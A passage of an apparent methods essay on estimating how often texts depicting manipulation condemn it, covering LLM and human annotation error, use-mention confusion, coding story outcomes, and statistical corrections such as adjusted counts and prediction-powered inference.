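| Letters to the editor | 27.8% |
| Interviews | 32.5% |
| Commentaries | 33.6% |
| Parliamentary debates | 36.1% |

A moral word is part of a moral argument about one time in three in parliamentary debates and about one time in eighteen in non-fiction books. Counting moral words would therefore greatly overstate how much moralizing history books contain. These figures don't measure how common moralizing is in each genre, because every snippet contains a word from the list.

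A single round of labelling also missed many moralizations. Three experts reread the test-set snippets that the first annotators had labelled neutral, and reclassified 278 of them as moralizations. Moralizations then made up 45% of the test set, compared with 18% of the rest of the corpus. Becker and colleagues attribute this gap to the rereading, but 278 snippets out of 1,584 account for only about 18 of the 27 percentage points.

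The team then gave five language models seven prompts and scored the results by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the F-scores for moralizations and neutral snippets. Cohere's Command A scored 0.55 with a minimal prompt and 0.78, the best result, with detailed instructions taken from the annotation manual. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 0.36 to 0.70. The five models' best scores ranged only from 0.68 to 0.78, so the wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt didn't reliably help.

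The most worrying result for estimating a rate comes from 150 snippets that people and models labelled with the same instructions. Two student assistants found moralizations in 23–24% of them, three experts in 38% on average, and the models in 59%. Many of the models' extra cases were neutral uses of words like "duty" or "wrong", sometimes inside a quotation. When models missed a moralization, it was usually because the demand was only implied.

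Moralization involves a demand, which condemnation doesn't require. "He lied to her for a year, and it was cruel" condemns the lie but makes no clear demand. An appeal to care for the elderly is moralization, though it condemns nobody. But a reader applying either label has to tell a moral judgement from the mere use of a moral word, so there is little reason to expect condemnation to be much easier to identify.

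### Do people miss moral content?

Becker and colleagues treated the human majority as correct, so they counted the models' extra cases as errors. Skorski and Landowska (2025) did not assume this in *Beyond Human Judgment*, and they reached a very different conclusion. They compared how Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and nearly 700 annotators judged which of the five moral foundations were expressed in more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts.

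Their method is Bayesian, which here means that it treats the true label of each text as unknown and works out how probable each possibility is. It also estimates how reliable each annotator is. For a text with labels y₁, y₂ and so on:

P(true label is k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". π(k) is how common label k is overall, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the probability that annotator 1 answers y₁ when the true label is k.

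Suppose that 30% of texts express harm. For a given text, one good annotator, who finds 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, says yes. Two weaker annotators, who find only 40% and also wrongly flag 5%, say no. A majority vote would give "no", but the formula gives odds of 0.3/0.7 × 0.8/0.05 × (0.6/0.95)² ≈ 2.7, or a 73% chance that the text expresses harm.

By this measure, people missed 52.7% of the moral content on average and models missed 19.4%, but models had a higher false alarm rate, 16.1% compared with 10.1%. If the same error rates applied to condemnation, and 40% of the texts in a sample really condemned manipulation, the estimated rate would be 25% from human labels and 42% from the models' labels.

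These figures warrant caution because the method infers the truth from the annotators' labels, and Skorski and Landowska entered each model as one more annotator. The model's answers therefore affect which labels count as correct. This matters most for the news extracts, which have only 1.3 human labels each on average, so the model often supplies one of only two votes. The formula also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If the word "dictator" misleads both a model and a careless reader, the formula treats their shared mistake as evidence that the label is correct.

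The tweets and Reddit comments have between three and four human labels each, and people still appeared to miss far more there than the models did, so a shortage of labels doesn't fully explain the gap.

Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to check a selection of posts where a model had labelled much more moral content than people had. The expert agreed with the model on most of them. A hand-picked selection can't confirm the overall error rates, but some of the examples are persuasive. In one, the writer calls a therapist's conduct "immoral and extremely disrespectful", yet no annotator had marked any moral content. In a less persuasive example, the writer asks whether the French president should get rid of "the Algerian dictator". Claude labelled the post as expressing concerns about harm, fairness and authority, which seems a lot to infer from two short sentences.

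People probably do miss moral content, since Becker and colleagues' experts also found plenty that the first annotators had overlooked, but how much they miss is much less certain. Both studies found that models report more moral content than people do, and whether the extra cases count as correct or as errors depends largely on what the researchers used as the correct answer. Skorski and Landowska's task also differs greatly from identifying condemnation, because a text that praises kindness expresses a moral foundation without condemning anything.

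### Quoting manipulation in order to condemn it

People who condemn manipulation often have to quote it. A page for victims of abuse may warn that a controlling partner will say "nobody else would put up with you". Philosophers distinguish between using a sentence, as the partner does, and mentioning it, as the page does. A classifier that confuses use with mention could label the page as approving of manipulation, or discard it as an example of manipulation.

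Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, used pairs of posts to measure how often models mistake mention for use. One post in each pair contained hate speech or misinformation, and the other was a reply arguing against it, often repeating some of its words. GPT-4 made this mistake in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation.

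GPT-4 did better when the team asked it directly whether a post was harmful, but it still labelled 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. The error rate was 15.8% when the model had also confused use with mention and 4.5% when it hadn't.

When replies to misinformation contained quotation marks, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of them, compared with 10% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that writers quote directly when the language is more severe. The model also made fewer mistakes on replies that used words like "fake" and "lies", and more on polite corrections with words like "please". A calm advice page that quotes an abuser at length may therefore be especially easy to misread.

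GPT-4 wrongly flagged far fewer replies when its prompt explained the difference between use and mention, gave examples and told it to reason step by step. The share wrongly flagged as hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and the share wrongly flagged as misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. The model caught slightly less of the real hate speech, 78% instead of 80%.

More recent tests suggest that the problem persists and that definitions don't always fix it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied slurs that members of the targeted group sometimes use with pride. They gave 300 posts to eight AI systems and compared the results with labels from people in those groups. Agreement was close to chance, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30.

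They then added definitions of proud and hostile use to the prompt. This improved the labels of some systems but made those of Llama 3 and WildChat worse. The explanations changed more than the decisions, because the models repeated the wording of the definitions whichever label they chose. The score of one moderation system, ShieldGemma, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but only because it became more lenient towards both hostile and proud posts. The systems in this test are fairly old, and the strongest current models may do much better. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that trigger words in harmless contexts are still the main cause of genuine false alarms in a newer safety classifier.

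Confusing use with mention would make the condemnation rate too low, because it removes texts that condemn manipulation. The detectors in the previous stage probably push the rate up, since they find condemned manipulation more easily than uncondemned manipulation. The two errors could partly cancel, but nobody has measured either one for manipulation, so relying on this would be unwise.

### Long documents and irony

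Nearly all of this evidence comes from short texts. *Author's Sentiment Prediction* (2020) points out that the texts in stance research are usually no longer than a forum post, and Becker and colleagues' snippets are at most five sentences long.

Even in a news article, a sentence can be hard to interpret without outside context. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) labelled moral events in 474 American news articles for *MOKA*. The key event in one sentence is that the Defense of Marriage Act was "invalidated". The word sounds negative and the sentence doesn't mention same-sex couples, so a reader needs the headline and some knowledge of what the law did to see that the event helped them. For similar reasons, Lei and colleagues had annotators read each article in full before labelling anything.

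Novels are much harder to label because the condemnation can come long after the manipulation. Suppose a researcher cuts a 120,000-token novel into 240 passages of 500 tokens. In passage 40, a man lies to his wife about where her inheritance went. In passage 200, the narrator calls this the cruellest thing he ever did. A labeller who sees one passage at a time will mark passage 40 as neutral and may not count passage 200 as a depiction at all, in which case the estimated rate omits the condemnation.

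A model can now read the whole novel at once (Claude Sonnet 4 could already take 200,000 tokens in 2025), but it still has to connect the remark in passage 200 to the right lie. It may also apply a general impression of the man to incidents that nobody in the book judges. A more careful procedure would list the incidents first, then search the rest of the book for a judgement of each one and record where it appears. The location matters for training because developers usually cut very long documents into shorter stretches, so a model may learn from the lie and the judgement as two separate examples. A plot can also punish or reward the liar without any comment from the narrator.

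Irony can mislead even a labeller who reads the whole text. Becker and colleagues list it among the reasons models missed moralizations. C. S. Lewis's *The Screwtape Letters* consists of advice from a senior devil to his nephew on how to lead a man astray. Each letter, read alone, gives instructions for manipulation from someone who approves of it. The book as a whole condemns the advice, but almost the only direct statement of this is in the preface, where Lewis reminds readers that the devil is a liar.

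Daniel Defoe's *Moll Flanders* poses the opposite problem. The preface promises that every wicked act in the story brings misfortune, which is enough for a "condemning" label under the strict scheme. Moll then lies, steals and marries under false pretences for several hundred pages, and ends up repentant and comfortably off. Critics still disagree about whether Defoe meant the preface seriously.

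## Reading judgement from how a story ends

A storyteller can condemn a liar without explicitly criticizing him, by having someone catch him. A researcher could therefore label a story's stance by recording what happens to its manipulator. This picks up condemnation that a search for moral statements would miss, but it requires reading each story to the end, and the ending can give a wrong impression of the story's stance.

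### Coding an outcome

The procedure has five steps. Here is a short invented story to try them on.

> Piet told his aunt that the council was going to demolish her cottage, and bought it from her for a third of its value. The council had no such plan. He let the cottage to holidaymakers and made good money. In the second winter the river washed away the kitchen wall, and Piet, who had never insured the cottage, lost all the money he had. His aunt, who now lived in a flat on the hill, sent him a card that said, "You did warn me it was coming down."

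| Step | Answer for this story |
|---|---|
| Identify the manipulator and the act | Piet lies about a demolition to get the cottage cheaply |
| Follow the manipulator to the end | He earns rent for a year or so, then a flood ruins him |
| Code the outcome (punished, rewarded, both or neither) | Both |
| Decide whether the outcome follows from the act | The rent does, the flood doesn't |
| Record how the narrator and other characters respond | The narrator passes no judgement, the aunt mocks him |

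Labellers could disagree even about a story this short. One who looks only at where Piet ends up would code him as punished, while one who also counts the rent would choose "both". The codebook has to include a rule for this before labelling starts. It should also include an instruction to follow each manipulator separately, since an accomplice may go to prison while the ringleader goes unpunished.

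The fourth step is the hardest. Piet's lie doesn't cause the flood, so within the story his ruin is bad luck. But he owns the cottage only because he lied, and the author chose to flood it. Many readers would call that poetic justice. A strict labeller would count only losses that the act causes, such as being sued or cut out of the aunt's will, while a looser one would also count a misfortune that the author seems to have chosen as a fitting punishment. As with stated condemnation, recording which kind of link the labeller found is safer than forcing a single answer.

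The aunt's card is the only sign of disapproval in the text. If she had written "So sorry about the house", a labeller couldn't even tell whether she knew about the lie.

### Can machines connect a plot to a judgement?

No existing dataset seems to cover all five steps. The nearest ones test whether a model can connect a plot to a moral.

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) collected 12,000 seven-sentence stories from paid online workers. The sentences give a norm, a situation, what the main character wants, and a moral and an immoral way of getting it, each followed by its consequence. In one story, James wants to tire out his energetic dog. If he walks her on a lead, she flops on the floor when they get home. If he lets her run loose, she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

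The team trained a classifier to tell the moral actions from the immoral ones. It was right 79–84% of the time when it saw only the action, depending on how they divided the data, and 98–99% of the time when it also saw the consequence. The workers had tended to give good actions happy results and bad actions unhappy ones, so the classifier could get the answer from whether things turned out well. Emelin and colleagues had not asked for this pattern, and they argue that it mostly reflects real life. That may be true of letting a dog off the lead, but it is less obviously true of fraud. A model trained on these stories would learn to treat the outcome as the judgement, and that assumption needs testing.

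Guan, Liu and Huang (2022), in *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories*, gathered stories from websites. Their dataset, STORAL, has 4,209 Chinese and 1,779 English stories, each of which implies support for or opposition to some behaviour. Annotators separated the moral from the plot, which could be hard even in a fable because a character often speaks the moral. In one story, an astrologer gazing at the stars falls into a muddy hole, and a villager tells him to pay more attention to what is in front of him. The annotators removed this advice and made it the moral, but left in the villager's jibe that he can't see what is at his feet.

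In one STORAL task, a model chooses between a story's real moral and a copy with one word reversed, such as "unity is weakness". Both options have the same topic, so the model has to work out which one the story supports. A version for manipulation could offer "lying to get your way is shameful" and "lying to get your way is clever".

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed results. It tested whether models could pick the right moral from five options for each of 709 fables, mostly Western and averaging 133 words. Some of the wrong options came from other fables with similar characters. GPT-4o wrote another after seeing only the opening of the fable.

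| Model | Chose the correct moral | Chose the moral based on the opening |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-o3-mini | 66.3% | 16.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.4% | 29.3% |

Random guessing would score 20%. The most common mistake for every model in the table was choosing the moral that fitted the story's opening. A labeller who made the same mistake with a story about a con artist would judge it by the part where the con is going well.

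Models did worse on other versions of the test. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each moral separately as true or false, it accepted 92% of the correct ones, but also about a fifth of the wrong ones. Marcuzzo and colleagues then replaced the correct moral with "none of the other options". Claude chose that option only 17% of the time, and GPT-4o, which did best, only 30%. In 38% of the cases where Claude picked a wrong moral instead, it had already rejected that same moral as false. Models that so rarely answer "none" may also underuse the code "neither", and find a punishment or reward in stories that have none.

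These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably score higher. But Marcuzzo and colleagues warn that models have very likely seen the fables and their morals in training, so a higher score could reflect better memory. When they swapped the characters, added misleading traits and surrounded the fables with empty sentences such as "A fact is a fact", GPT-4o's score fell from 84.0% to 71.7%.

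Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write morals for a wider range of material, including novels, films, television, news and personal stories from social media, and found that it could approximate the morals people gave. But a story can have a moral without condemning manipulation, since a moral such as "Look before you leap" blames the person who fell.

### What characters do and how stories portray them

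Mitran, Wu and Piper (2025), in *Probing Narrative Morals*, scored a character's conduct separately from the story's attitude to that character. They wrote 16 questions about the main character's actions and used GPT-4o to answer them for 2,697 folktales from 55 countries, all in English. One question is about cheating or lying, and another is about betraying someone. Answers range from 1 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). A second score, from 1 for a villain to 5 for a hero, records how the story portrays the character. The team included this score because storytellers sometimes celebrate people who do harm and treat helpful people as fools.

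GPT-4o rated 54.6% of main characters as positively portrayed and 26.0% as neutral, which leaves about 19% portrayed negatively. Portrayal correlated more strongly with good conduct (0.68) than with bad conduct (0.45). This fits the many tales with a likeable trickster, though Mitran and colleagues give no separate figure for liars.

Five trained students checked the method on 50 tales. They agreed with one another only moderately (alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.44). GPT-4o's portrayal scores correlated with the students' average at 0.83, and its answers on fairness, the group that includes lying, at 0.66. GPT-4o tended to mark more moral content than the students did, so the team subtracted the average difference before comparing regions.

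In one tale, a spoiled princess takes everything her parents own and banishes them. Later she gets into trouble, goes to work for a fairy who first appeared as an old woman, learns compassion, and earns the chance to see her parents again. Four of the five students gave her the lowest score for cheating or lying, and the other gave her a 2. GPT-4o gave her a 3, possibly because it counted the fairy's disguise as deception by the princess. The students' scores for how the tale portrays her ranged from 2 to 4, perhaps because some judged her by how she behaved at the start and others by how she behaved at the end.

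Anyone using the questionnaire to code outcomes would need to add a question about what has become of the character by the end. They would also need to extend it beyond main characters, because the manipulator in a folktale is often the stepmother or the wolf.

### When the ending and the judgement disagree

Bad luck can ruin a manipulator whom the story doesn't condemn. In many heist stories the plan fails because of a flat tyre or a nervous driver, and the audience is supposed to feel sorry for the crew. It is correct to code these thieves as punished, but their punishment isn't evidence that the story condemns them.

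A story can also condemn a manipulator who goes unpunished. In one MORABLES fable, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who will remove it. A crane puts her head in his mouth and pulls it out. Instead of rewarding her, the wolf tells her she should be grateful that she still has a head. He gets what he wanted and suffers nothing for breaking his promise. The moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked", which condemns him while giving his victim advice.

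So although researchers have measured how often fiction and television punish wrongdoers, a punishment rate can't stand in for a condemnation rate. If p is the share of stories in which the manipulator is punished, a the share of those stories that condemn the manipulation, and b the share of the remaining stories that condemn it, then

condemnation rate = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Suppose that 60% of stories punish the manipulator. If 90% of those stories and 50% of the others condemn the manipulation, the condemnation rate is 74%. If those shares are 70% and 10%, it is 46%. In the miniature stories that Emelin and colleagues collected, the shares are close to 100% and 0%, so the condemnation rate nearly equals the punishment rate, however common punishment is. For ordinary fiction, researchers would have to estimate both shares by reading a sample.

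Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl* (2012) shows how difficult b can be. Amy fakes her own disappearance and frames her husband, Nick, for murder. She later kills a former boyfriend, tells the police that he kidnapped her, and goes home. By the end she is pregnant, nobody has charged her, and Nick has agreed to stay. A labeller would code her as rewarded, and the reward clearly follows from the manipulation. But Nick, his sister and a detective all know what she is, and at the very end Nick tells Amy he feels sorry for her because she has to be herself every day. The fifth step of the procedure finds plenty of condemnation that the third step misses.

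Binau, Melnick and Abecassis (2019), in *The Importance of Morally Satisfying Endings*, studied how readers responded to the novel's ending. They collected 39,436 Amazon reviews of the novel, but limited the final analysis to the first 2,000, all from 2012, so that the film couldn't influence the results. They compared these with 14,460 reviews of eight other bestsellers.

Reviewers mentioned the ending in 52.4% of *Gone Girl* reviews, compared with 25.7% of reviews of the other novels. After allowing for review length, those who mentioned the ending of *Gone Girl* rated the book about 0.6 stars lower than those who didn't. For the other novels, those who mentioned the ending gave ratings about 0.3 stars higher. The most common adjective for the ending was "disappointing" for *Gone Girl* and "great" for the other novels.

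Binau and colleagues conclude that readers expect a story to punish wrongdoing and resent an author who leaves it unpunished. Some reviewers did say so, including one who had hoped for "either justice on Nick's side or the demise of Amy". But the study counted words like "end" and "ending", not complaints about justice. Two of the adjectives most distinctive of the *Gone Girl* reviews were "anticlimactic" and "flat", which sound more like objections to the writing. One of the comparison novels, John Grisham's *The Racketeer*, also has a narrator who deceives the authorities and ends up rich and free, but the study pooled the eight novels, so it can't show whether Grisham's readers minded that ending.

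If a corpus contains both the novel and its reviews, reviews that condemn Amy raise the corpus's condemnation rate but don't change the novel's label, because they are separate documents. And a reviewer who calls the ending awful may be condemning Flynn for letting Amy win, without judging what Amy did.

### Asking readers whom they wanted to win

A survey can collect readers' judgements more directly than product reviews do. For *Graphing Jane Austen*, Carroll, Johnson and colleagues (2012) asked scholars and students of Victorian literature to fill in an online questionnaire about characters in British novels, from Austen to Forster. About 519 people completed 1,470 questionnaires, covering 435 characters from 144 novels. Respondents assigned each character a role, such as protagonist or antagonist, and rated their own reactions, including anger, contempt and liking.

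Readers in the survey also reported whether they had wanted the character to succeed, whether the character did succeed, and whether that success was a main feature of how the story turned out. Comparing the first two answers identifies the cases that outcome coding gets wrong, in which a manipulator succeeds against readers' wishes or fails when readers wanted him to succeed.

Readers' reactions mostly matched the characters' roles. On a combined measure of dislike, antagonists scored 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations above the average character, and protagonists about 0.4 below it. The exceptions included Becky Sharp, the charming schemer of *Vanity Fair*, and Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*, who tended to provoke dislike mixed with pity or grudging admiration. An average rating hides the disagreement about manipulators like these, so researchers should also publish the spread of ratings.

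Readers can also like a character without approving of everything the character does. Of the 74 people who rated Emma Woodhouse, 72 called her a protagonist. Yet Emma steers her friend Harriet into refusing a farmer's proposal while insisting that she would never advise her, and Mr Knightley tells Emma that she was wrong. A survey about manipulation would have to ask what readers think of the act as well as the character.

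It would also need more readers per character. The average here was 3.4, and Emma, Elizabeth Bennet and Jane Eyre alone accounted for 223 of the questionnaires. People who study Victorian novels may also judge them differently from other readers. A survey of any size records what readers think, which is only indirect evidence of the text's stance.

### Whole novels and unreliable narrators

To code a novel, software has to track a character across hundreds of pages. *LLM_annotate* (2026) describes a program built for similar work. It splits a book into chunks, has a language model note what the characters do in each, matches up the different names for the same character, and lets a person check the results. Matching names is important when coding manipulators, who often use false ones. In Patricia Highsmith's *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Tom Ripley murders Dickie Greenleaf and then lives as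 him in Rome. A program that relied on the names could record Greenleaf as still alive and cashing cheques.

An unreliable narrator causes a more basic problem, because the labeller may not know who the manipulator is. The first half of *Gone Girl* alternates between Nick's account and Amy's diary, in which she grows more afraid of her husband. Amy invented much of the diary to incriminate him. A labeller who stopped halfway might well record Nick as the manipulator and Amy as his victim. Labellers can correct for this by making a provisional list of manipulative acts on the first reading and revising it after the last page.

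In their survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) distinguish the events of a story from the way the text presents them and from the act of narrating. An outcome label describes the events, but the labeller sees only what the narrator presents. They cite Brei and colleagues (2025), who used language models to judge whether a narrator is reliable. A similar check could flag the novels that need a human reader.

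### Stories without an ending

Some stories have no ending yet, such as a web serial that is still running or a television series between seasons. The labeller should code these as "unresolved" rather than "neither", which means that the story finished without rewarding or punishing the manipulator.

Suppose the manipulator is punished by the end in 40 of 100 stories and goes unpunished in 30, and the other 30 stories are unfinished. The punishment rate is 57% among the finished stories. Across all 100, it will be between 40% and 70%, depending on how the unfinished ones end. Reporting that range is better than coding the unfinished stories by what has happened so far, since writers tend to let a schemer do well until late in the plot.

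Cutting long documents into fixed-length stretches for training also creates unfinished stories. If the cuts fall at random, the chance that an act and its outcome end up in the same stretch is

1 − d/W, or zero if d is greater than W

where d is the distance between them and W is the length of a stretch, both in tokens. With stretches of 8,000 tokens, a fable almost always stays whole. The folktales that Mitran and colleagues used average 1,916 words, or roughly 2,500 tokens. If the lie comes a third of the way through and the punishment at the end, they are about 1,700 tokens apart and stay together 79% of the time. In a novel where 60,000 tokens separate them, they never do, and the stretch that contains the liar's downfall may no longer mention the lie.

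A rate based on stretches of text is therefore closer to what the model trains on than a rate based on whole documents, which describes what people wrote. The two rates could differ enormously for long fiction. Anyone who uses a language model to code the stretches also has to stop it from filling in endings from its training data. Given only the first act of *Othello*, a model may code Iago as punished because it was trained on the whole play. Requiring it to quote the lines that show the outcome would catch most of these errors.

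## Turning labels into a reliable rate

"Classify and count" is the simple way to estimate the condemnation rate from a classifier's stance labels: divide the number of depictions labelled "condemning" by the total in the sample. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) reports that this method usually estimates shares poorly. A classifier can label most texts correctly and still give a rate that is ten percentage points off, because the texts it wrongly labels "condemning" rarely balance the condemning texts it misses.

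### How mistakes distort a count

A stance classifier misses some texts that condemn manipulation and wrongly flags some that don't. Let c be the true condemnation rate. Let tpr be the classifier's recall on condemning texts, and fpr its false positive rate, meaning the share of all other texts that it labels as condemning. On average,

observed rate = c × tpr + (1 − c) × fpr

Suppose that tpr is 0.80 and fpr is 0.15, and that 30% of the fiction and 70% of the news that depicts manipulation condemns it. (These figures are invented, like those in the later worked examples.)

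| Genre | True rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fiction | 30% | 24% | 10.5% | 34.5% |
| News | 70% | 56% | 4.5% | 60.5% |

The observed rate is too high for fiction, where more texts don't condemn the manipulation and can be flagged by mistake, and too low for news, where more texts do condemn it and can be missed. These errors reduce the gap between the genres from 40 points to 26. If a classifier has the same error rates in both genres, the observed gap always equals the true gap multiplied by tpr − fpr, which is 0.65 here.

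*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below fpr ÷ (fpr + 1 − tpr) and too low when it is above. For this classifier, that value is 43%. A corpus with equal amounts of fiction and news would have a true rate of 50% and an observed rate of 47.5%, so the overall figure can be close to correct while the comparison between genres is badly wrong.

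### Reversing the errors

If we know tpr and fpr, we can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

c = (observed rate − fpr) ÷ (tpr − fpr)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and its result is often called an adjusted count. The correction turns 34.5% back into 30% and 60.5% back into 70%. To estimate tpr and fpr, researchers need a set of texts that both people and the classifier have labelled.

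The correction can give impossible answers. If the classifier flagged only 10% of sales guides, the formula would return a condemnation rate of −8%, which could mean that the classifier's false positive rate on sales guides is lower than 15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents that flagged no defects in one batch of conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction of this kind can recover a rate from a count of zero. The paper also warns against applying recall measured on one unit to another. For example, recall measured on whole novels can't correct a count of incidents.

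Error rates that differ between genres are a more serious problem. Novelists often leave condemnation implied, so suppose that recall in fiction is only 0.50. The classifier flags 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 25.5% of fiction. A researcher who corrects this with the recall of 0.80 measured on news gets about 16%, roughly half the true rate of 30%.

Measuring recall on a mixture of the two genres doesn't solve the problem. With equal amounts of fiction and news, the pooled recall is 0.71, and the correction gives 19% for fiction and 81% for news. That gap of 62 points is much further from the true gap of 40 than the 35 points from the uncorrected counts.

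Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which correcting two models' scores with the same error rates made a wrong result worse. The language models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and a third model marked the answers. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. But the marker was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (tpr − fpr was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's), and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction made Gemma appear 33 points behind.

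Fiedler recommends publishing error rates, with margins of error, for each group compared. For the condemnation rate, that means separate error rates for fiction, news, forums and how-to pages.

### A test on news and party manifestos

In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested these methods on a task similar to measuring condemnation. They used 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, machine-translated into English where necessary. Experts had labelled each sentence with any of 19 values it appeals to, such as security or achievement. For example, a sentence saying that underwater noise harms marine animals appeals to the protection of nature.

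The classifier gives each sentence a probability for each value, and a threshold turns that into a yes or a no. Yeste and Rosso compared the resulting counts with the expert labels on 14,569 sentences not used in training. The last two columns of the table show the average size of the measured differences between groups relative to their true size, so 1 means the sizes matched on average and 0.5 means the measured differences were half as large as the true ones.

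| Method | Total number of value mentions | Manifestos against news | Between languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count, threshold of 0.5 | 39% too low | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Count, threshold with the best benchmark score | 28% too high | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Count, thresholds matched to the experts' rate | Within 1% | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | Within 1% | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted counts (four versions) | Within 4% | 2.6 to 3.9 | 1.6 to 2.0 |

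The first two rows come from the same classifier, so changing the threshold alone moved the total from 39% too low to 28% too high. The benchmark score, macro-F1, does not count sentences correctly left unlabelled, so when a value is rare, a classifier scores better by labelling generously. Condemnation is probably more common among depictions of manipulation than any one value is among news sentences, so the overcount might be smaller, but a threshold chosen for a benchmark is still poorly suited to counting.

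The matched thresholds in the third row make the classifier label each value as often as the experts did in a separate sample. The total was almost exactly right, but only because the test documents resembled that sample. Totals for single languages were still off by 16.5% on average, and by as much as 45%. A threshold that gives the right condemnation rate for a whole corpus could be as far off for a single genre.

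As the invented example would suggest, the adjusted counts got the total about right but made the differences between manifestos and news up to 3.9 times too large. For the value that covers equality and justice, the classifier found 55% of the relevant sentences in manifestos and 41% in news, and it wrongly flagged 8.1% of the other sentences in manifestos and 2.8% in news. Both differences raised the count for manifestos, which happened to offset the usual shrinkage of the gap between the two sources. The correction assumed that error rates were equal in both, so it enlarged a gap that was already about right. One version estimated a difference of 30.4 points when the true difference was 10.2.

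Yeste and Rosso also tried measuring the error rates separately in each group. This removed most of the bias in the comparison of manifestos with news, but the samples were too small to measure the rates precisely. The experts' labels showed nine statistically significant differences between manifestos and news, and this method detected none of them.

Labels from a language model, Gemma-2-9B, were worse than the classifier's. With examples in the prompt, it overcounted value mentions by 61% or 86%, depending on whether a separate step first checked that the sentence expressed any value. After training on the expert labels, it undercounted them by 54%. It also reversed one of the differences between manifestos and news. The experts found appeals to excitement and novelty in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, but Gemma found them in 1.7% and 4.9%.

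Gemma-2-9B is a small model from 2024, and today's best models would probably do much better. But a model that labels individual texts more accurately can still have different error rates in fiction and news, so researchers would need to check its counts too.

### Correcting with a hand-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating tpr and fpr. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the classifier's rate on a large collection and subtract its average error on a small sample that people have also labelled:

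estimate = classifier's rate on all texts − (classifier's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose a classifier labels 100,000 depictions of manipulation from fiction and flags 25.5% of them as condemning it. People then read a random 400 of these depictions and find that 124 (31%) condemn the manipulation. The classifier had flagged 106 of those 400 (26.5%), so its rate on the sample was 4.5 points too low. Adding 4.5 points to the original 25.5% gives an estimate of 30%.

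The method works whatever kinds of mistake the classifier makes, if the 400 texts are a random sample of the 100,000. If researchers choose them because they look interesting, or reuse a sample from another genre, the estimate can be badly biased. Lee and colleagues point out that an adjusted count is safer in one respect, because it stays correct even when the hand-labelled texts contain an unusually high or low share of condemnation, as long as the classifier's error rates are the same in those texts as in the full 100,000.

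In Yeste and Rosso's test, correcting each language's estimate with its own annotated documents worked best. The expert labels showed 126 significant differences between languages. Matched-threshold counts detected 49% of these, and prediction-powered inference detected 86% with about 58 documents per language. With about 22 per language, the figures were 51% and 60%, respectively. With about six, the correction did more harm than good.

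Twenty documents per genre can supply many labels, because these documents contained about 28 sentences each and every sentence had its own labels. Twenty-two of them supply more than 600 labelled sentences. A study that gives each document a single stance label would get only 22 labels from them, far too few for correction.

The 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √(variance of the classifier's errors ÷ n + variance of its labels ÷ N)

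where n is the number of hand-labelled texts and N the number that only the classifier has labelled. N is usually huge, so the second term hardly matters. The margin depends mostly on how often the classifier is wrong, and a poor classifier can make the estimate less precise than the hand labels would be alone. A later version, called PPI++, guards against this by giving the classifier's labels less weight when they are less informative.

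Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive formulas for the precision of each method and prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than adjusted counts in large samples. Applied to the example, with recall of 0.50 in fiction and 0.80 in news and 400 hand-labelled texts in each genre, their formulas give these margins:

| Method | Fiction | News |
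|---|---:|---:|
| Hand labels only | ±4.5 points | ±4.5 points |
| Adjusted count, error rates measured in each genre | ±11.3 points | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.9 points | ±4.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 points | ±3.6 points |

For fiction, the basic version of prediction-powered inference does slightly worse than ignoring the classifier. PPI++ does better, but it helps only about as much as hand-labelling 16% more texts. For news, where the classifier is better, it helps about as much as hand-labelling 59% more. If implied condemnation is as hard to detect as the evidence on stance labelling suggests, the estimate for fiction may have to rely mostly on hand labels.

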